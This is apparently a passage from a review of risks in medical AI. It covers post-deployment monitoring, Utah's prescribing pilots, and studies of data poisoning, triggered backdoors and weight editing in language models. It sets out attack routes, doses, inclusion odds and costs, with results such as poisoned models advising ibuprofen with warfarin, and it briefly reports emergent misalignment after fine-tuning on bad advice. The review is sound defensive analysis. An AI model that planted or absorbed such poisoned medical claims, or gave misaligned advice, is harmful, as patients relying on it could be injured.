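These calculations also show when Kellogg and colleagues' pooling works. Suppose their imaginary hospital reviews 100 outputs a week from each of its three summary tools. If each sample contains five errors, none of the individual charts signals, but the pooled chart does, because 15 errors in 300 outputs is 5%, above the pooled limit of 4.4%. If one tool has eight errors and the others have two each, the faulty tool's own chart signals, but the pooled chart does not, because the pooled rate is 4%. The hospital should keep both kinds of chart,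 since pooling helps only when the tools share the problem.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls the scarcity of labels an open problem. To detect a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4%, a clinician would need to review about 1,140 outputs per period, which would take 95 hours at five minutes each. An AI judge costs less per output but needs a larger sample, because its mistakes obscure the change. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, it would flag 6.5% of outputs before the doubling and 8% after it, and detecting that difference would take about 4,700 outputs per period.

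The physician Ravi Parikh told Scientific American that "many institutions are not routinely monitoring the performance" of their algorithms. In the same article, Nigam Shah, who led the ChatEHR paper, asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

### A forced-choice panel

Laboratories check their instruments using control samples with known values. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried to develop a similar check for chatbots. In each of 190 trials on March 25, 2026, Harada asked ChatGPT 5.4 to imagine two items as solid objects of the same size and choose the harder one. Some items were materials, such as oak and steel, and others were abstract concepts that come up in sensitive conversations, such as death and kindness.

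Harada converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

After rescaling, marshmallow scored 0 and steel 100. Death scored 87, justice 76, kindness 14 and life 6. A hospital could save these scores, repeat the trials after an update and investigate if the scores change.

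ChatGPT gave the same answer each time for all 64 pairs that Harada repeated. Such low variation would make a later change easy to see. But Harada ran only a single session and observed no drift, so the study could not show that the panel detects it. The model could also have copied its earlier answers if the trials ran in one conversation.

The scores also depend on how the test is set up. More than superficial changes to the task's wording reversed 3 of 36 choices. In an earlier pilot, life scored higher than kindness and silence scored 50, whereas in the later test life scored lower than kindness and silence scored 21. Before treating a shift in scores as drift, a hospital would have to be sure that the test itself had not changed.

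Even a real shift in these scores would be hard to interpret, since nobody has shown that they are related to safe advice. A model could start recommending the wrong antibiotic for patients on warfarin while still rating death as harder than kindness. Harada presents the panel as a complement to clinical tests. Most hospitals would do better to use the same 190 trials for a fixed set of clinical questions.

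### Staged review in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which physicians review an AI's prescriptions less closely as it treats more patients. Nolla Health's AI writes new acne prescriptions, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample.

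Starting with full review is sensible, but 100 patients are too few to establish that errors are rare. If physicians found no errors among 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which may be acceptable for mild topical drugs but would not be for a drug like warfarin.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from launch. It makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and allows it to share data with the state and outside auditors the state has vetted. The company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

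In a separate Utah pilot, Legion's AI renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the AI passes if they agree with it on more than 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and this time the AI needs more than 99% agreement. The pilot then moves to monthly random samples.

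The first stage allows at most four disagreements, so an AI whose decisions physicians would reject 3% of the time would still pass about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, but by then about 30 decisions that physicians would reject could already have taken effect. Agreement may also overstate accuracy if the physician sees the AI's decision before forming an opinion. Both designs would be stronger if full review restarted after every model update, because the earlier results come from the old version.

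Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah has since expanded the programme, and the newest pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

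### Monitoring rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Those reports can reveal severe harm, but they are a poor way to detect a doubled error rate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still working out how to measure AI performance in use. It asked for public comment on this in 2025, but the request creates no new duty. Kellogg and colleagues expect the FDA's approach to include continuing checks for changes in models and data.

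The FDA has also awarded a contract to develop a panel of language models that evaluates AI-generated radiology reports across one million examinations, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). That many examinations would make small changes detectable, but models that agree can still be wrong, as in Chen and colleagues' test.

The European Union's medical device rules already require manufacturers to collect and review data on their products after sale. The EU's AI Act will add monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including AI-enabled medical devices. Kellogg and colleagues summarise these duties as tracking data, assessing performance, and identifying and addressing new risks. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk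 systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Much of this depends on whether a tool legally counts as a medical device, and an ambient scribe that only drafts notes may not. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and that the organisations using a product check its safety in their own work. If no regulator enforces the developer's part, a hospital can use its contract to require the vendor to give notice of updates, identify the exact model version and provide access to the logs.

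## Poisoned pretraining data

A hospital can monitor a tool but does not thereby gain access to its pretraining data, so researchers study poisoning by training their own models on text containing a known amount of false material and comparing them with models trained on clean text. These experiments show that a small amount of planted text can change what a model writes about medicine. How much planted text it would take to change the output of a current commercial model is far less certain.

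### How planted text reaches a model

Developers collect most pretraining text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages. Common Crawl is the largest public archive of crawled pages. Anyone who can publish a page, edit Wikipedia or post a comment can put text where a crawler may find it, without access to the developer's computers. Software extracts the text from the copied pages and filters out duplicates, spam and badly written pages. These filters mostly check form, so a fluent article with a false claim about a drug can pass.

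If many such articles repeat the claim in different words, the model learns an association that can affect its answer to any question on the subject. The user does not have to type a trigger, the special word or pattern that activates some other kinds of poisoned behaviour.

Most planted text would never get that far. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with test text in their own copies, and ran the copies through the software behind Dolma 3, an open training set:

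P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, somebody who wanted 250 planted pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. But to plant that much, an attacker would have to post on every page in the crawl that has comments. The estimate may also be too high, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and could not see all the sites' spam protection. Other developers' filters may let through a larger or smaller amount.

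Wikipedia now gives attackers less scope to poison pretraining data than it once did. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, calculated that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of the training data of OLMo, an open model, through Wikipedia alone. Well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which made up 4.3% of the data. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%, although the 0.067% is a share of documents rather than tokens.

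### An experiment with false medical articles

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment on medical text, a simulated attack on a public training set called The Pile. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and found more than 14 million mentions of them in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents.

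In the paper's supplement, the researchers sort The Pile's sources by whether an attacker could insert false text if someone rebuilt the collection today. Most mentions of medical topics came from PubMed, which the US National Library of Medicine oversees, but many came from Common Crawl, whose pages nobody verifies. The researchers class Wikipedia as protected, although they acknowledge that a well-timed edit could get through, so the exposed share depends partly on how they classified the sources.

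The team used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles with an average length of 600 tokens. It then trained models from scratch with these articles in place of some of the ordinary text:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share replaced | False tokens | Equivalent in 600-token articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.4 billion | 1% | 314 million | 523,000 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.4 billion | 0.5% | 157 million | 262,000 |
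| 4 billion | 104.7 billion | 0.001% | 1 million | 1,700 |

The smallest dose, which concerned vaccines, was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens. In a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Alber and colleagues put this at 2,000 articles and the cost of generating them at five dollars.

The larger doses were heavier than any realistic attack. The team wrote 50,000 articles for each of the three fields, so training at the 1% dose probably used each article about ten times. The articles covered ten topics per field, and the other ten served as controls.

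To measure harm, the researchers had each model continue short openings, such as a drug's name followed by "risks". Clinicians who did not know which model had written a passage judged whether it could harm a patient. The openings were ordinary phrases, though *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls them "adversarial prompts", and the attack had no trigger.

The models trained at 0.5% and 1% produced more harmful text about the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, about other medical subjects. The clean model was trained on ordinary text from The Pile, but a matched control would have been trained on true articles in the same style as the false ones. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the wider harm came from the false claims and how much from repeated training on GPT-3.5's prose.

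At the smallest dose, harmful content rose by 4.8%. This could mean a rise from 10% of passages to 14.8%, or from 10% to about 10.5%. The first reading is much more plausible, because detecting the smaller rise would take more than 60,000 passages per model, and the clinicians read hundreds.

Even so, the size of the effect is uncertain. If the clean model's rate was 10% and clinicians read 500 passages from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 0.7 to 8.9 points. The supplement describes 0.001% as the smallest dose that raised the rate significantly, but a smaller dose might have a smaller effect that this experiment could not detect.

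TechSpot also reports that more than 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to use without the equivalent for the clean model, which makes mistakes too. The rates don't apply to ordinary questions about vaccines, because six of the ten openings in the vaccine test were about risks, side effects or safety.

Some coverage went well beyond these results. Tangermann's headline says that the "whole thing" becomes compromised, which overstates a rise of about five points. The team poisoned only its own models. It used GPT-4 only for a tool that screens outputs and LLaMA 2 only for a cost estimate, but NYU Langone, where the study's senior researcher works, says that the team injected misinformation into both.

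### Equal scores on medical benchmarks

Alber and colleagues found that poisoned models matched clean ones on five benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and two medical sections of MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions. They concluded that standard tests can miss poisoning. This is probably right, but equal scores in models this small are weak evidence for it.

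Most of the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 had three times as many parameters as the larger of Alber and colleagues' models and about three times as much training text, yet it scored only about 26% on MMLU as a whole. Their models therefore probably scored close to chance on the exam-style questions. A model that guesses gets almost no answers right through knowledge that poisoning could corrupt, so its score would stay about the same however much false text it was trained on.

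The harm test, which involves reading the text a model generates, can reveal a change that the exam misses. Even a model that fails every exam question can have learned which words tend to follow "vaccine side effects".

A better reason to expect benchmarks to miss poisoning is that they contain few questions on any one topic. Suppose a strong model answers 90% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions correctly, and an attack then makes it fail all 25 questions about one group of drugs. Its score would fall by about 1.8 points, barely more than the margin of error, even though its advice on those drugs would be useless.

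Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, provide firmer evidence from Qwen3.5-9B, a much more capable model. They trained it further on false statements about capital cities and compared it with a matched control trained on the true versions. On 14,042 MMLU questions, the poisoned model scored 0.31 points lower than the control, a difference easily explained by chance. In separate runs of the same kind, the model preferred the false capital in 99.6% of direct tests.

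Both models scored about four points below the original Qwen model because the extra training itself reduced performance. Anyone who compared the poisoned model only with the original would have blamed the false statements for nearly all of that loss.

### Share of the data or number of documents

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. Their estimate keeps the poisoned share of the training data at 0.001%. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned articles rather than their share, 2,000 might be enough. Their own experiment cannot show which matters, because adding poisoned articles for a model of fixed size raises both.

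Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not succeed with 100.

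Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. The number of documents also mattered most when the team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

Triggered gibberish differs from a medical falsehood in a way that could change this result. A nonsense trigger appears nowhere else in the training text, so the planted documents have no competition. A false claim about a drug has to compete with everything true that the model reads about it:

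share of text on the point that is false = F / (F + T)

Here *F* is the number of planted passages and *T* is the number of true ones. For a nonsense trigger, *T* is zero, so the share is always 100%. For a drug, 2,000 planted passages alongside 8,000 true ones make up 20%. In a training set 20 times as large, with 160,000 true passages, the same 2,000 make up 1.2%. Models do not follow these proportions exactly, but by this reasoning a medical falsehood should get harder to plant as the training set grows.

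Graf and colleagues' experiments fall between these cases. Without using a trigger, they planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, including Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model gave the higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to work out how many planted tokens it read:

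| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift towards the chosen company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Models trained on similar numbers of planted tokens shifted by similar amounts, even though those tokens' share of the training data differed tenfold. Souly and colleagues' finding therefore seems to extend to at least some untriggered beliefs. But these beliefs probably contradicted less of the other training text than a false claim about insulin would. For example, another of the planted preferences concerned the comfort of Citroën and Renault cars, and the web contains relatively little text that directly compares the two.

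If accurate text weakens the effect of poisoned text, rarely discussed subjects are the most vulnerable. Of Alber and colleagues' topics, depression, stroke and blood pressure were among the most often mentioned in The Pile, and specific drug names were among the least. The danger of combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is well documented, so the planted articles in the hypothetical patient's case would have to outweigh a lot of accurate text. There might be almost no accurate text to counter a false claim about a new drug for a rare disease.

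Heavy coverage of a topic does not fully protect a model, however. Vaccines are a very common subject online, but the smallest dose of planted articles still had a measurable effect, possibly because they reinforced the large amount of vaccine misinformation already on the web.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Before release, developers fine-tune a model and usually add preference training, which teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones. Alber and colleagues did neither with their main models. They did test three remedies on poisoned 4-billion-parameter models: an instruction to follow the best evidence, retrieval of PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output.

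That result is weak evidence about commercial products. According to the supplement, the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text, so the first two remedies had little chance of working. The tests may also have been too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a remedy that completely removed a rise from 10% to 14.8%, clinicians would need to read about 580 passages with the remedy and 580 without it.

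Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and planted false comparisons in 0.1% of the pretraining data, for example that California is larger than Texas. After fine-tuning and preference training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. However, the dose was about 100 million tokens, a hundred times the smallest that Alber and colleagues used.

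The same study tested three triggered behaviours. Writing gibberish and repeating private instructions survived. Complying with harmful requests did not, although the trigger still made the model's replies less coherent.

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At a dose of 0.1%, about 40% of the original shift remained in the model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in those with 709 million and 1.3 billion. At the smallest dose, the largest model's shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. The researchers used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so the remaining 2.3 points could be noise.

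However, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that one triggered behaviour survived every later stage of training and was stronger in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of later training depends on whether it covers the planted subject. When Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models further on text that left out the affected countries, the false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers. Training on the true capitals, by contrast, restored the models' preference for the right answer when they were asked directly. Clean text can also help against a trigger, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on it slowly weakened the switch to German.

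Medical fine-tuning would therefore be more likely to correct a falsehood about diabetes or asthma, which any set of medical questions covers, than one about a drug that appears nowhere in the fine-tuning data.

### Applying the results to current models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Developers now use trillions of tokens, often after selecting the better sources, and their models train on a much larger amount of accurate medical text than Alber and colleagues' did. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning changes during training as well as with model size, so results from a short training run may not hold for a long one.

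Alber and colleagues also put their articles straight into the training data, so all of them reached the model. A real attacker's articles would first have to get through web crawling and filtering, which Graf and colleagues' test comments rarely did. Even if the articles got through, a commercial model may look up current guidance or work through a problem before it answers, and either step could reveal that a planted claim is false.

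Curation seems less effective against false medical claims than against triggers. Zhang and colleagues argue that planted claims would pass most filters because they are in normal English, while filters for garbled or toxic text might catch some of the other attacks. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from the less natural attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. A developer could therefore block the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues studied and still train on a false statement about a drug.

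Size may not protect a model either. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as training sets grow, because attackers have more places to plant text and the number of documents they need hardly changes. The argument is strong for attacks that use triggers and plausible for subjects that few pages discuss. It is weakest for well-established medicine, where the amount of accurate text grows along with the training set.

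The most likely targets are therefore narrow, obscure topics. A few thousand articles claiming that warfarin is safe with every antibiotic would probably not change a leading model's answers, but the same number of false articles might change its answers about a drug with only a few hundred accurate pages online. Honest mistakes and commercial promotion can have the same effect without an attacker, because they enter the training data by the same route. TechSpot notes that Alber and colleagues also raise this problem, and that even PubMed contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

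A direct test at full scale would require a developer to train a poisoned model and a matched control, which would be very expensive. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which developers plant harmless triggered behaviours at several doses in a large training run and check which ones survive in the finished model. Planting harmless invented facts about obscure subjects in the same way would resemble medical data poisoning more closely.

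## Poisoned fine-tuning data and edited model weights

False text on the web is diluted by trillions of other tokens in pretraining. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, often a few thousand examples, so a few hundred false answers can make up most of what a set contains on a subject. The model is also trained on these answers late, in the question-and-answer format users will see. An attacker therefore needs less material than in pretraining, but must have access to the dataset, the people who prepare it or the finished model file, rather than just the ability to publish a web page.

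### Access to the later stages

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes relies on everyone who writes or handles them. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who could add false records during their normal work. Developers also get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such a firm, but that there is less research on whether this is feasible than on whether an attacker could plant text on the web.

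The third route is a shared model file. Groups that want to keep patient data on their own computers often download an open model from a public repository, fine-tune it and upload the result for others. An attacker who uploads a tampered version doesn't need access to a hospital's systems, only for the hospital to choose that file.

### Harmful advice on real discharge notes

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned fine-tuning on prevention, diagnosis and treatment. They used GPT-4 to summarise 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care patients at a Boston hospital. For each patient, a language model wrote one ordinary and one harmful answer to each of three questions: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which tests to order and which drugs to prescribe. The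 harmful answers advised against the vaccine, called for unnecessary scans, or recommended prescribing ibuprofen with warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and six open models on answers for 1,000 of the notes, and tested most of them on the other 200. This table gives the share of test patients for whom two of the models made each recommendation:

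| Recommendation | GPT-4o, ordinary training | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, ordinary training | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug pair | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

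Any fine-tuning could change a model's advice, so the study compared the poisoned models with models fine-tuned on ordinary answers, which are close to matched controls. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to 8% of patients before fine-tuning and to 87% after training on ordinary answers. The poisoned models also behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, so they had not just memorised the style of one hospital's notes. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues produced similar shifts by adding malicious instructions to the prompt, without changing the model.

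The poisoned models gave this advice in response to ordinary prompts, with no trigger, which makes the effect easy to measure but would also make the attack easy to notice. A hospital pharmacist would soon see that a tool was recommending ibuprofen with warfarin for most patients. The vaccine task is also artificial, since the notes date from 2001 to 2012, years before COVID-19. The main results are counts of recommendations rather than physicians' judgements of harm, although the team found clearly dangerous cases, such as recommendations for MRI scans in unconscious patients with pacemakers.

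Poisoning barely changed scores on ordinary medical tests. The team compared poisoned versions of GPT-4o with their controls on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, making nine comparisons in all. The poisoned model scored lower in six and higher in three, with an average fall of about 1.4 points. Two of the falls, 3.7 points on MedMCQA after the vaccine training and 6.5 points on PubMedQA after the drug training, look too large to be chance. But a hospital with only the poisoned model would see a MedQA score of about 80% and have no reason for suspicion. This is better evidence that benchmarks fail to detect poisoning than Alber and colleagues' results, which came from much smaller models.

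### Why the necessary dose varies so much

The models in those benchmark tests had trained only on harmful answers, and the ones in the table probably had too. When Yang and colleagues mixed harmful and ordinary answers, harmful advice became more common as the poisoned share rose. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at around 75%, while for vaccines and ultrasound it kept rising. They conclude that attacks on complex medical tasks need a higher share of poisoned data than attacks on general ones.

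Other researchers have needed far less poisoned data. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make a model insert a chosen word, such as a country's name, whenever it wrote a poem. The attack used no trigger. In 11 of 12 open models, the most effective version put the word into more than 70% of poems. The average over all 16 versions was 38.8%.

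This difference may have little to do with the difficulty of medicine, because the effect of poisoning probably depends on the share of poisoned examples among those on the same subject, as it seems to in pretraining. In the poem experiment, the 1,000 clean examples came from 20 other tasks, so the ten poisoned examples were the only poems in the set. In the mixed medical sets, each ordinary answer contradicted the harmful answers to the same question. At a 50% dose, the training data contained as many answers in favour of the vaccine as against it.

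A trigger avoids this competition. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Abtahi and colleagues generalise from results like this, writing that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care system whatever the size of its dataset. Their claim is plausible for triggered attacks but too broad for false advice on a common subject.

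In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in experiments outside medicine that adding clean data can strengthen a triggered attack. They instructed one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A second copy, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

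They attribute this to the contrast that the ordinary lists provide. If every training example mentions Michael, nothing links the German influence to his name in particular. A hospital could therefore test a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone, find no effect, and then create the problem by mixing the batch with good data.

### Editing the weights directly

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed models' weights directly instead of training the models on false examples. Earlier research had suggested that some layers of a language model link a subject, such as insulin, to facts about it, rather like a lookup table. The team calculated a change to one such layer that linked the subject to a false claim. The change affected about 1.1% of the model's weights.

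The researchers tested the method with 1,025 false biomedical statements on four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. One statement was that insulin treats low blood sugar, which it actually worsens. Editing a model sharply raised the probability of the false completion and lowered that of the true one, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The false fact also spread to related text. After one edit, a model described nitroprusside, a blood-pressure drug, in several contexts as a treatment for high blood sugar.

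Han and colleagues call the edits hard to detect because perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. But perplexity is an average over many tokens, so one altered fact would hardly change it. Their claim is plausible for a single edit but much less so for many, since Huang and colleagues' cancer-guideline edits made a model's other clinical answers much worse.

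After the team attacked Llama-3 8B with false statements related to US medical licensing questions, the model changed its answers to 36% of the questions. The changed answers were not necessarily wrong, and the model kept its original answers to the other 64% even though the edits targeted those questions too. GPT-4o wrote the 1,025 test entries, and a physician checked only 50 of them. Three of the 50 were not fully consistent with the intended false statement, so the share of flawed entries in the full set could be as high as about 17%.

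Editing a model's weights is tampering with the model, not data poisoning, because no false document or answer enters a training set. A developer looking for the cause could inspect every training example and find nothing wrong, since the fault came in with the model file. The attacker also needs access to the weights themselves, which outsiders don't have for hosted models such as GPT-6.2 or Claude, and then has to get somebody to use the altered copy. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, also treats the two as separate threats.

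Han and colleagues report that their edits worked better than data poisoning, but they tested poisoning by fine-tuning small parts of a model on the false statements. Poisoning might have worked better with a set of a thousand varied answers like the one Yang and colleagues used. When an official original exists, the best protection against an edited file is for the hospital to compare a code computed from its copy with the one the developer published. This does not help with a file that a third party has legitimately fine-tuned, because its code will differ from the published one anyway.

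### Two early experiments on smaller models

*BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest, attacked four models that read intensive-care notes and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. When the notes contained a trigger, the models gave the attacker's chosen prediction about 90% of the time. On notes without the trigger, their AUROC stayed within 0.03 of the clean models'.

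Making the model predict death for 90% of survivors is much clearer evidence of an attack than making it predict survival for 90% of the patients who died. About 88% of the test patients survived, so even a clean model may predict survival for many of those who died. Besides using false data, the researchers altered the training procedure to make the model focus on the trigger.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tested both poisoned training examples and edited weights on BioGPT, a biomedical model based on the design of GPT-2. They fine-tuned one version of it on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. One poisoned model recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, for diarrhoea.

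The study measured how often the chosen terms appeared and the quality of the text, but included no clinical rating of harm. It concludes that poisoned answers are hard to tell from clean ones using standard measures. This is true of fluency but not of the score for word overlap with the correct answers, which fell from 0.85–1.00 to 0.69–0.73 after poisoning and to 0.25–0.31 after editing.

Current models differ from those in both studies in size and in what they are trained to do. The mortality predictors belong to the BERT family, whose common versions have at most a few hundred million parameters, and they output a label instead of writing advice. GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Developers now train far larger models to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests and often reason before answering. The two studies show that these kinds of attack can work on clinical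 text, but their success rates are little evidence of how often the attacks would succeed on a current model.

### Unsafe advice in ordinary training sets

A training set can contain dangerous advice even if no one has poisoned it. HealthCareMagic-100k is a widely used collection of about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. Shi, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every exchange for harmfulness from 1 to 5 in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Only 27.68% received a 1 or 2, which the paper calls relatively safe.

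An AI model scored the exchanges using a rubric written for AI replies. A score of 1 means the reply declines or redirects the request, and a 2 means it gives only warnings or general information. One of the rubric's five risk categories is the unlicensed practice of medicine, which includes prescribing a specific drug or dose, so a doctor who correctly prescribes an antibiotic could score badly. Not all of the other 72% of exchanges are dangerous, and nobody knows what share a panel of physicians would reject.

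Some of the replies are certainly dangerous, and clinicians confirmed the faults in several examples. A parent wrote that a ten-year-old boy with an ear infection had gone cold and sweaty, with a temperature of 93.8°F (34.3°C). The doctor replied that a low temperature was generally harmless. A student with a stiff jaw, fever and shortness of breath asked about tetanus and received a vaccination schedule instead of advice to go to an emergency department.

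Shi and colleagues then trained two small models separately on 50,000 unscreened exchanges and on a safer set, made up mostly of answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten. On a patient-safety test, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers 38.0% of the time after training on the unscreened data and 74.7% after training on the safer set. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 69.7% and 86.3%. Scores for general medical ability differed by less than half a point, so a test of ability alone would have missed the safety gap. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the rewriting instructions and the test used the same five risk categories. The paper compares the training sets only with each other, so the gap does not show how much the unscreened data reduced safety.

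Physicians judged another large collection far more favourably. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians helped to review 362,130 questions with worked answers. About 14% of the questions were dropped during the process. Of the rest, 81% needed no edits, and only 0.44% of those with complete records got the lowest score for medical accuracy. The two results do not conflict, since both the data and the standards differed, but they show that a figure like 27.68% is a poor guide to medical training data in general.

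Bad advice in fine-tuning data can also affect a model's answers on other subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o models fine-tuned on incorrect advice in one field, such as car maintenance, began to misbehave on unrelated questions. The effect depended on the share of incorrect data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that accuracy and safety fell sharply when 10% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was incorrect. In the first paper, human-written data caused misbehaviour on unrelated questions only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent, which is somewhat reassuring for datasets like HealthCareMagic.

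A hospital that finds bad answers in its fine-tuning data may do better to correct them than delete them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on a mix of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones cut misbehaviour on unrelated questions by about a third and improved the model's medical answers. Deleting the same quarter had little measurable effect.

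### How the studies compare

| Study | Access needed | Dose | Outcome measured | Clinical realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuning data, or a model file that others will use | Up to 100% of 1,000 answers | How often the model recommended a vaccine, drug pair or scan | Moderate: real notes and large models, but conspicuous errors |
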